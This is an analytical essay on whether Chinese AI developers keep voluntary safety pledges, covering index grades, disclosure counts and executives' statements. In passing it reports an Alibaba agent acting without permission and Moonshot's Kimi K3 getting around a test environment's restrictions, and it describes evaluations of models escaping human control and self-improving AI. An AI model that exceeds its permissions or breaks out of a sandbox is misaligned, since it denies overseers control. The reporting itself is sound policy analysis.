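Six researchers in China, Britain and the United States published *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* in November 2025, and a conference version followed in June 2026. They found that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all failed to publish a framework, as had five of the other seventeen signatories of the Seoul commitments.

Twelve of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories therefore kept this promise, and none of the three Chinese ones did. If the eight companies that didn't keep it were picked at random from the twenty, they would include all three Chinese companies only about 5 percent of the time, so the pattern is probably not chance. But nationality may not be the reason, since all three are start-ups, and a small company may find it harder to write a framework than Google does.

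The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, seemed to contradict this finding the same month. In a table on eight companies' compliance with the Seoul commitments, it listed Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, as having published a framework it was still putting into practice. OpenAI, whose framework is a well-known public document, received the same rating, but the institute didn't name or describe a framework for Zhipu in the table.

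The institute has since taken the opposite position. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July with evidence up to 3 June, states that Zhipu has no published framework and recommends that it publish one. It doesn't mention an earlier framework that Zhipu might have withdrawn. The June 2026 version of the November paper also keeps its original finding. On balance, the evidence suggests that Zhipu had not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, and that the table was wrong.

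The institute may have relied on Zhipu's own description. The institute's table cites survey answers as the basis for its ratings of Anthropic and xAI, and Zhipu could likewise have told the institute about an internal framework. That would be better than none, but the Seoul text requires a published framework.

In August 2026 Zhipu presented its GLM-5.3 model as a rival to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). This marketing would make it awkward for Zhipu to argue that its models are not yet advanced enough for the commitments to apply.

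The release of GLM-5.3 is also the best evidence that Zhipu takes some of these risks seriously. Zhipu delayed publishing the model's weights, citing safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI said no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before, as far as they knew. Zhipu also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work.

This resembles the practice described in the Seoul text. But Zhipu published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what test result would have made it withhold the weights permanently. A company that delays a release on safety grounds also advertises how powerful its model is, so commercial motives may have played a part.

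### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades nine leading AI companies in its Index, including Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who had welcomed the companies' Seoul commitments in 2024. Reviewers also received a summary of Chinese AI regulation so they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure.

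Anthropic, which came first, is included here for comparison:

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| **Overall (maximum 4.3)** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

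Zhipu and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-. Some companies outside China also failed. The American company xAI scored 0.65 and the French company Mistral scored 0.33, both below Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud.

Outside experts gave pledges little credit when grading safety frameworks. Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no framework to assess, and signing relevant safety commitments raised their scores only slightly. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud also got some credit for having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Alibaba has not signed the Seoul text, so the AIIA pledge is probably among the commitments that counted in its favour. DeepSeek also signed the AIIA pledge but still received an F.

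Zhipu finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall. It had signed the stricter Seoul commitments and was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's 35-question survey, but neither seems to have raised its score much. Reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers, however. They noted that it had built some safety research into its products and had ways to respond to incidents and reduce threats when staff used its models internally.

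All three companies failed on risk assessment because they offered reviewers "little to no substance". Zhipu had done better in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where it was one of two companies that had begun to share more about how they assessed risk, joining Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute looks at each company's current flagship model, so Zhipu may have disclosed less about its newer model than about its older one.

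All three companies did best on current harms. This area relies heavily on tests of how models behave, which outsiders can run without the company's help. Alibaba Cloud did better on these tests than reviewers had expected, and they praised it for being open about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. One of its AI agents had taken actions without permission, but reviewers thought the company had handled the incident properly.

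Reviewers criticized the three companies most harshly on existential safety, meaning their plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. They found little sign that the companies had thought about the issue, and described leaving it entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". A company that did this would be content to sign a text drafted by a state think tank and would have little of its own to add.

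The institute recommended, in identical wording, that Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each publish a framework and governance structure, do more safety research of their own instead of deferring to regulators, and set up a whistleblower policy. The identical wording suggests that reviewers had little evidence about how the companies differed on these points.

Missing evidence also affects the governance grades. Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower who reported a sexual assault, while Zhipu got an F with no reported case of retaliation. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate at Zhipu and DeepSeek, while others pointed out that neither had a known incident.

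The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't distinguish poor safety practices from poor transparency. On two of its indicators, companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which it organised. Its grades are therefore better evidence of how much a company has disclosed than of how dangerous its models are.

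### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis searched for safety results for every model that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

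A release counted only if the developer had published specific results for that version of the model. General statements about safety did not qualify. The results could concern harmful answers, attempts to get around a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site on computer security. The two accounts together give this breakdown:

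| Releases | Number | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| Result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Result published, timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |
| **Total** | **857** | |

The first three rows add up to the 31 releases with results. The other 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

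When companies published a result after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. The delay matters most for open models, because anyone who wants the weights can download them before the developer reports a weakness six weeks later.

Even the nine results that were ready at launch were fairly limited. Only four covered how safely the model behaved. Just three documents included tests for help with cyberattacks or biological risks, and SecurityLab reports that the document for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of such dangers.

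Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. SecurityLab calls them the most noticeable gap because 93 percent of them had no published results. That share is slightly lower than the 94.9 percent for all releases, but reasoning models stand out because they are improving fastest, so an untested one is likely to be more capable than an untested model of another kind.

The 3.6 percent figure may make the companies' record look worse than it is, because it counts every release equally and developers often release a model in several sizes and versions. A company that tested its largest model thoroughly and then released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10 percent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that Concordia AI counted companies instead and found that three of thirteen Chinese developers, or 23 percent,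 had published results of risk evaluations.

The count also leaves out private tests. If SemiAnalysis counted only what developers published, the count leaves out tests by outsiders such as CAICT as well. Outside testing could therefore grow without changing the figure.

### Whether the pledge made a difference

The SemiAnalysis count can't show whether the AIIA pledge made companies more open, because it combines almost four years before the pledge with less than two years after it. The share of models with results could have risen or fallen after the pledge and still produced the same total. Suppose, for illustration, that the nine companies released 400 models before the pledge and 457 after it. If all 31 results came afterwards, the share would have risen from zero to almost 7 percent. If 15 came before and 16 after, it would have fallen slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 percent.

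Comparing publications from before and after the pledge would still not be enough to show its effect, because companies might have become more open without it. Chinese developers gained many more users abroad in these years, and Chinese regulators published new safety standards. To separate the pledge's effect from the effects of such changes, researchers would need to compare companies that signed with companies that did not.

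Seven of the nine developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun, signed the pledge in December 2024. If those seven had then started publishing many more results while the other two had not, this would be some evidence that the pledge worked. If all nine had improved equally, the pledge would probably have made little difference.

The totals reported so far are not divided by date or company, so neither comparison can be made from them. SemiAnalysis could presumably make both from its own data, since it knows who released each model and when. Even then, two companies are a very small comparison group, and both are start-ups that differ greatly from Alibaba or Tencent. Comparing them with the three start-ups among the signatories, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, would be more informative.

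The five companies that joined later would not affect this comparison, because none of them is among the nine developers. CAICT counts them as signatories of the original pledge, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes them as signatories of the updated July 2025 version.

A low figure would not prove that signatories had broken their word, either. A company could meet the AIIA pledge's requirements on testing and transparency with private tests and a page of general warnings, and SemiAnalysis would still find no result. The figure is better evidence of how little the pledge demands. Twenty-one months after most of these companies promised transparency, outsiders still can't find a safety result for the great majority of their models.

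### How Western companies have kept their promises

Western companies have also left voluntary promises unfulfilled. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the closest thing to an audit of a pledge, used a detailed rubric to score the public conduct of sixteen companies that had agreed to eight commitments drawn up by the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

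Those zeros have the same weakness as the F grades in the AI Safety Index. Companies that hold valuable model weights almost certainly protect them somehow, so a zero probably means that a company had published nothing relevant. But the study improves on the reviews of Chinese companies in one way, by scoring each company on each promise it had made. Researchers could do the same for parts of the AIIA pledge, for instance by checking whether each signatory has named a safety leader or whether its model documentation describes any risks.

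American companies have a better record of publishing frameworks than Chinese ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarises Siddiqui and colleagues' analysis of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. The researchers found that American laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically.

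Several American companies have since weakened the most important promise in their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning a company that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors without making anyone safer. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step seems serious enough to justify stopping.

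The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer objected that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Conditions of this kind can leave no company obliged to stop. Suppose two companies each find their newest model too dangerous to release, and each has promised to stop only if its competitors do. Each can carry on without breaking its promise because the other has not stopped. The promise to halt in the Seoul commitments, which all four American companies signed, contains no such condition.

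Outsiders noticed the American retreat because the companies had published their frameworks, so anyone could compare the old and new versions. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise to halt in the Seoul text but have published no framework in which they could weaken it. The companies that signed only the AIIA pledge never promised to halt. Chinese companies have a better record of not going back on such promises mostly because they have made fewer of them.

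xAI's case shows that a published framework is no guarantee of safety either. Its framework has thresholds, but reviewers found that nobody at the company had clear authority to act when a model crossed one, and xAI scored below two Chinese companies that have no framework at all.

American companies also face legal requirements to publish frameworks, in addition to their own pledges. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect a year later. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Part of the gap between American and Chinese companies may therefore reflect differences in law rather than in how seriously they take their pledges.

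Chinese law does not require developers to publish a safety framework or to test for catastrophic risks. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 issued the third version of its safety framework, which covers AI that improves itself, deceives the people testing it or breaks out of a controlled environment. According to SecurityLab, the framework sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models. A Chinese company that publishes nothing about these dangers still complies with Chinese rules, even if it has broken a promise it made in Seoul.

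## Whether a joint pledge spares executives from speaking in their own name

In theory, a joint pledge lets a company show that it takes AI risk seriously without making any executive stand out. The company signs under its registered name, so the signature belongs to a legal entity rather than a person. All the signatories share the same wording, so critics have no reason to single out one company over a phrase. An official body has also approved the text, so anyone who attacks it is attacking a ministry's think tank.

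The separation between company and person is thin in some cases. Anyone who objected to DeepSeek's signature would know that Liang Wenfeng founded the company. Still, signing almost certainly exposes an executive less than giving a speech does. The harder question is whether companies use the pledge in place of statements that their executives would otherwise have made. If they do, four things should be true:

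- The pledge names no executives.
- The pledge contains stronger warnings than the signatories' executives give on their own.
- Executives refer to the pledge when someone asks them about risk.
- Companies respond to public controversy about AI through the alliance or another joint body.

The public record clearly supports only the point about names.

### Who speaks for the pledge

The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) lists no individuals as signatories of its pledge. This is weak evidence that the pledge spares executives from speaking in their own name, because the signatories of the Seoul commitments and the EU's AI Pact are also companies. But organisers can give executives a visible part in a joint pledge. The heads of American companies signed the White House agreement themselves, and Zhang Peng supplied a statement when Zhipu signed in Seoul. No executive is known to have made a statement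 to accompany the AIIA pledge.

Officials and academics did most of the talking when CAICT released the 2025 Framework. An executive vice mayor of Shanghai opened the three-hour session, followed by an official from the National Development and Reform Commission. Concordia AI names seven notable participants in the keynotes and panels, all scientists, professors or directors of state think tanks. People from industry also took part, but Concordia AI doesn't report anything they said about risk.

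The session's warning about weapons misuse came from CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, rather than a company executive. Yu runs the institution that wrote the pledge, so he could safely go beyond its wording. The pledge's text does not include his warning, so executives of signatory companies still cannot cite the pledge when they speak about weapons. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, an academic who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control.

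Companies may have been content to leave such remarks to people with official standing. Or the organisers may simply have given the best places to officials and famous scientists, as conference organisers often do.

### The responsible leader inside each company

Commitment I weakens the case that the pledge protects individuals, because it requires each company to designate a leader responsible for safety. If an intruder stole users' files from a company's servers, officials could ask for that leader. Without one, managers could more easily blame one another.

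The pledge does not require a company to publish the leader's name or to choose someone senior. A chief executive could appoint a middle manager, who would take the blame if something went wrong. CAICT observes that a single business department usually handles AI safety in large companies, which suggests that many of these leaders are well below the top. In a start-up, the leader might be one of the founders.

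The clause creates accountability within the company and perhaps towards officials, but not towards the public. CAICT asked signatories how they had organised their safety teams, so it may know who many of these leaders are. An executive who signed up to avoid attention from journalists could therefore get more attention from the state, which would leave someone who mainly fears political trouble worse off.

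### What the signatories' leaders have said

The AIIA pledge mentions no catastrophe, so an executive doesn't have to say much to go further. Leaders and senior staff of five signatories have made statements that allow a comparison:

| Person | Date | Statement | Compared with the AIIA pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu | March 2024, October 2025 | Signed statements on red lines for AI and on banning the development of superintelligence | Stronger |
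| Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba | September 2025 | Called human-level AI inevitable and superintelligence the next stage | No warning |
| Chen Deli, senior researcher at DeepSeek | November 2025 | Warned that AI could take most people's jobs | Stronger on jobs, silent on control |
| Eric Xu of Huawei | September 2026 | Argued that Chinese labs should build faster | Weaker |
| Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360 | October 2026 | Called loss of control certain | Stronger |
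| Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu | November 2026 | Warned that self-improving AI creates new risks for human oversight | Stronger |

Speaking alone in Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (30 September 2025), Zhang gave a cautious forecast. He said superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects, and he found the concept too vague to tie to a specific date. The next month he joined many others in signing a much more alarming text, the call for a ban on developing superintelligence. This supports the idea that shared wording makes it easier to speak about risk. But Zhang signed that text personally, and no Chinese official body had organised it.

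Tang has gone further when speaking alone. He considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems, a critical path to human-level AI but also a source of new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). He also called for international cooperation to make such systems safe for the whole world (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Four months earlier, he had publicly argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers, while the Chinese government was still considering whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best open models (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

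The most alarming statement comes from Zhou, whose company was among the first seventeen signatories, and it goes far beyond anything in the pledge. In TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全* (2026), an interview published on 14 October, he called loss of control over AI certain and unavoidable. He also thinks that an AI could betray humanity without being conscious.

Zhou had reasons to feel safe saying it. 360 sells security products, so predicting that AI will go wrong also helps advertise them. He also ridiculed the American companies in the same interview, so he was unlikely to look like their ally. He joked that a company would now be embarrassed to say it had human-level AI unless its model had escaped control or hacked something. He also described people who press the accelerator while shouting for the brakes, apparently meaning labs that warn of danger as they race ahead.

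Alibaba's chief executive, Wu, fits the hypothesis better. According to NBC News's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, his keynote made Alibaba the first established Chinese technology giant to explicitly invoke both human-level AI and superintelligence. Wu described a superintelligence that could keep improving itself, but he presented it as where AI was heading, not as a danger. Alibaba's joint AIIA pledge contains a stronger warning than this keynote, his best-known speech.

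DeepSeek's staff seldom speak in public, but Chen Deli, a researcher at the company, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and thought that technology companies would have to act as "defenders" when AI took over most work. The pledge does not mention unemployment. Sending a researcher may be another way for DeepSeek to keep its founder out of view.

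The pledge is therefore milder than what the leaders of Zhipu and 360 have said, and stronger than what the leaders of Alibaba and Huawei have said. This comparison probably overstates how outspoken Chinese executives are, because journalists report striking remarks and ignore dull ones. Many signatories' leaders appear to have said nothing notable about severe risk, and the pledge may well be their companies' strongest statement on it. But their silence alone does not show that the pledge replaced statements they would otherwise have made. Liang Wenfeng, for example, was already keeping a low profile before DeepSeek signed.

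### Personal signatures on joint statements

Between a speech and a company pledge there is a middle course, which is to sign a joint statement by name. The wording is shared, but the signature belongs to a person. At least four people from Chinese AI developers have done this:

- **March 2024, Beijing:** Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, on red lines for AI
- **September 2024, Venice:** Tang Jie of Zhipu, on safety frameworks and government oversight
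- **July 2025, Shanghai:** Zhu Yibo of StepFun, on AI that may deceive humans and escape their control
- **October 2025:** Zhang Peng again, on superintelligence

None of them needed a company pledge to endorse a warning about severe risks. The first three signatures came before the AIIA pledge, which allows a rough test. If the pledge gave companies a safer substitute, their leaders should have signed fewer statements by name after December 2024.

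Signatures by people from companies that signed the AIIA pledge fell from three before it to one afterwards, excluding StepFun, which did not sign the pledge. These numbers are far too small to show a trend, and they partly reflect who was invited to particular meetings. Zhipu accounts for three of the four signatures, and its chief executive signed again after the pledge. The list may also be incomplete.

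Signing could have been easier for two of the four: Tang, who is also a professor at Tsinghua, and Li, who is also known as a researcher. A scientist who signs a statement drafted by other scientists can present it as a professional opinion. A businessman like Zhang can do this less easily, so his two signatures are better evidence against the hypothesis than Tang's or Li's.

### Whether executives cite the pledge

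No signatory's executive is known to have answered a question about AI risk by pointing to the AIIA pledge. The nearest example is Zhang Peng's mention of the Seoul commitments at the June 2024 conference, before the AIIA pledge existed. It shows only that an executive may cite a pledge.

Tang had an obvious opportunity to cite a joint pledge in September 2026, when he announced in a post that GLM-5.3-Flash, a Zhipu model, had helped to optimise the infrastructure it ran on. He said that in two weeks this had roughly tripled the amount of work the system could handle. iFeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) quotes him as writing that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that the smallest possible loop already existed. He reassured readers that people still set the goals, build the environments that give the model feedback, and review every high-risk change. The safeguards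 he described were Zhipu's own, and iFeng's account of the post does not mention a pledge.

Absence from news reports is weak evidence, though, because a journalist would probably leave out an executive's reply that the company had signed the industry's safety commitments. Transcripts of results briefings would be better evidence, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Zhipu are all listed companies whose executives take questions from analysts. A researcher could search the transcripts for mentions of the pledge and compare how executives answered safety questions before and after December 2024, which nobody appears to have done.

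### Who spoke for Chinese companies in September 2026

Two controversies in one week gave Chinese companies good reason to defend themselves. On 8 September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of industrial-scale distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Four of the six had signed the AIIA pledge. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that warned of AI escaping human control and called for a slowdown. He also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from China.

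Most of the replies came from the state:

| Date | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Foreign and commerce ministries | Rejected the accusations about distillation |
| 13 September | Global Times editorial | Called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, state security minister | Warned that American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry spokesman | Condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" |
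| 14 September | Hu Xijin, commentator | Warned Chinese technologists about Amodei's motives |
| 17 September | Tang Jie of Zhipu | Announced the self-improvement loop |
| During the month | Eric Xu of Huawei | Argued that Chinese labs should build faster |

The commerce ministry defended the accused companies by describing distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, pointing out that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatening countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). Global Times journalists then turned to academics for backing, including An Bo of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who argued in Feng Yaren and colleagues' *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据* (2026) that public evidence did not support the claim that distillation was central to these companies' work.

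The same thing happened after Amodei's essay. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes the foreign ministry and Global Times but no Chinese executive. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also records a response from the commerce ministry. When Global Times investigated the American calls for a slowdown later that week, it interviewed "veteran Chinese tech analysts".

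AIIA, the joint body that issued the pledge, is not known to have spoken for the companies in either controversy, even though four of the pledge's signatories were accused. Most executives did let official bodies speak for them, which fits the wider idea behind the hypothesis, but they didn't need a pledge to do so.

The distillation case is an imperfect test because the accusation concerned copying rather than danger, and the pledge doesn't cover copying. The executives also had a good legal reason to stay quiet, since a denial could be used against the company if the American government later imposed sanctions or a competitor sued. A ministry can reject the accusation without taking on that risk.

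Amodei's essay is a better test because it centred on loss of control. Executives had plenty of approved language to use, including Xi Jinping's call in July for AI to "always remain under human control", quoted in AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

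In September 2026, an executive could have rejected Amodei's plan and repeated Xi's words about human control in the same statement. Few, if any, did so. If executives had been silent mainly because they lacked an approved text, they would be expected to have spoken then. Their silence suggests that official wording was not enough to make the subject attractive to them.

#### The risk of agreeing with Amodei

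The most direct evidence of personal exposure over AI risk is a column by Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times with a large following. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), he wrote that some people in Chinese technology circles were following Amodei's reasoning because they believed it would protect humanity. He called them friends whom he respected, and accepted that Amodei partly wanted to reduce risk. But he argued that Amodei also wanted to build a "cage" for Chinese AI and that China must never let down its guard against such a person.

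The column is more relevant than Jack Ma's speech because the people Hu criticised had talked about AI danger rather than financial regulators. It is also a much milder case. Hu named none of them, so it is unclear whether any ran a company, and there is no evidence that they suffered for their views. They risked being seen as helping a hostile foreigner. The AIIA pledge could not have protected them from this, because it does not endorse a slowdown.

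Agreeing with Amodei could also cost a company money. On 14 September, two days after his essay, Yicai reported a sharp fall in the shares of the two leading language-model companies listed in Hong Kong. In a headline that appears beside its *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026), Yicai attributed the fall to new fundraising and signals of a slowdown abroad. Zhipu had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60 percent of it, about 20 billion, for recursive self-improvement. A Zhipu executive who endorsed a slowdown that week would have been arguing against the work investors had just funded.

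This commercial risk may now be larger than the political one. Zhang signed the call for a ban on developing superintelligence in October 2025, before Zhipu had shareholders in Hong Kong. Eleven months later, the company was raising money for AI that helps to improve itself. Zhang would probably find the call harder to sign today, because self-improving AI is close to superintelligence, though not the same thing.

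### Moonshot and other companies that acted alone

Moonshot AI has never appeared on the known lists of AIIA signatories, yet in October 2026 it took one of the most specific safety measures of any Chinese developer. It announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent on the same test.

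Moonshot deliberately weakened a dangerous ability in its model and published by how much, which the pledge did not require of any AIIA signatory. But the released model still did about two and a half times as well on the test as its predecessor. The measure therefore slowed the growth of that ability without reversing it. Moonshot then published the weights in November, so it can no longer withdraw the model.

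Moonshot's motive is unclear. In August the earlier Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot may have wanted to show that it had learned from the incident, although it is not known to have connected the two. It may also have been worried about foreign regulators or actual attacks.

The announcement was a company's statement about its own model, so it required neither an executive to describe a catastrophe nor an industry body to draft the wording. A company can therefore avoid personal statements by its executives without a joint pledge if it puts the information in the documents that accompany a model.

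Other companies did something similar that autumn. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model, including independent evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. Most of this came after SemiAnalysis finished its count of published safety results in mid-September, so the companies' record has probably improved since.

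DeepSeek signed the AIIA pledge but also commissioned an assessment of loss of control, which suggests that signing was not enough to show concern about risk. The assessment covers one of the company's own systems and a danger that the pledge barely addresses, but it requires no more from Liang personally than the pledge did.

A company that publishes its own document takes a risk that a joint pledge avoids. If Tencent's evaluators find a serious weakness, the headlines will be about Tencent. A cautious chief executive might therefore still prefer the pledge. But the companies that published in autumn 2026 accepted this risk, and three of the five that Thorbecke describes (Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba) have leaders who seldom talk about catastrophic danger. Those leaders avoided personal attention even though their companies were exposed to it.

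### Rival explanations

Companies could have signed the AIIA pledge for reasons that have nothing to do with protecting executives. The explanations overlap, but each leads to a different expectation about who signs and what happens next:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting executives | Leaders stay quiet about risk or cite the pledge | Leaders of Zhipu and 360 kept speaking, and there is no known case of one citing the pledge |
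| Imitating Seoul | The Chinese text copies Seoul's main promises, and companies sign both | Some wording matches, but thresholds are missing and only three companies signed both |
| Anticipating rules | Pledges come shortly before regulation on the same subject | This happened with AI agents in 2026 |
| Reputation abroad | Companies with many foreign users sign and advertise it | Mixed, since state telecom firms signed and Moonshot did not |
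| Low cost | Companies sign easy pledges and avoid strict ones | Seventeen first signatories for the AIIA pledge, one Chinese signatory in Seoul |

Imitation explains CAICT's drafting better than it explains the companies' decision to sign. They could have followed OpenAI and Google directly by signing the Seoul commitments, but most did not.

Events in 2026 give some support to the idea that companies sign joint pledges because they expect rules. In May, according to AsiaOne, China's internet regulator issued joint guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Companies that had signed AIIA's agent safety commitments in February had a three-month head start. However, the rapid spread of OpenClaw that winter could have prompted both documents, and there is no evidence that the regulator used the commitments.

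A company that expects rules would sign regardless of how outspoken its leader is. This fits the list of signatories, which includes the companies of both the talkative Zhou Hongyi and the nearly silent Liang Wenfeng. If the pledge mainly protected executives, it should have appealed much more to people like Liang than to people like Zhou.

The organisers clearly cared about reputation abroad, but that is a less convincing motive for the signatories. China Mobile and China Telecom serve mainly Chinese customers and have little to gain from impressing foreigners with an AI pledge. Moonshot is not a signatory, even though its models are prominent enough abroad for a British government institute to test them.

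The ease of signing fits most of the evidence, but it can't explain why so few companies joined after the first seventeen. If signing is that easy, hundreds of AIIA's members should have been willing. Perhaps CAICT invited only a few of them, or perhaps the rest saw no benefit in signing.

It is hard to tell whether companies signed because the pledge required little or because it protected them, since a text that requires very little also exposes nobody. A stricter pledge with the same official backing would help separate the two explanations. Suppose CAICT asked companies to publish thresholds for severe risk and to stop work on any model that crossed them. Most of the current signatories should accept if they want official approval, but many should refuse if they signed the first pledge because it was easy.

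In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the China researcher Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Executives who want to talk about extinction can now cite *Qiushi*, a much better source than the AIIA pledge. If fear of political trouble kept them quiet, more of them should now begin to speak.

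There was little sign of this in the first weeks. Tencent's chief AI scientist had described self-improving AI as "a very plain idea", which is not a warning. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, the most prominent response to the American calls for a slowdown came from Gao Wen, who runs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).
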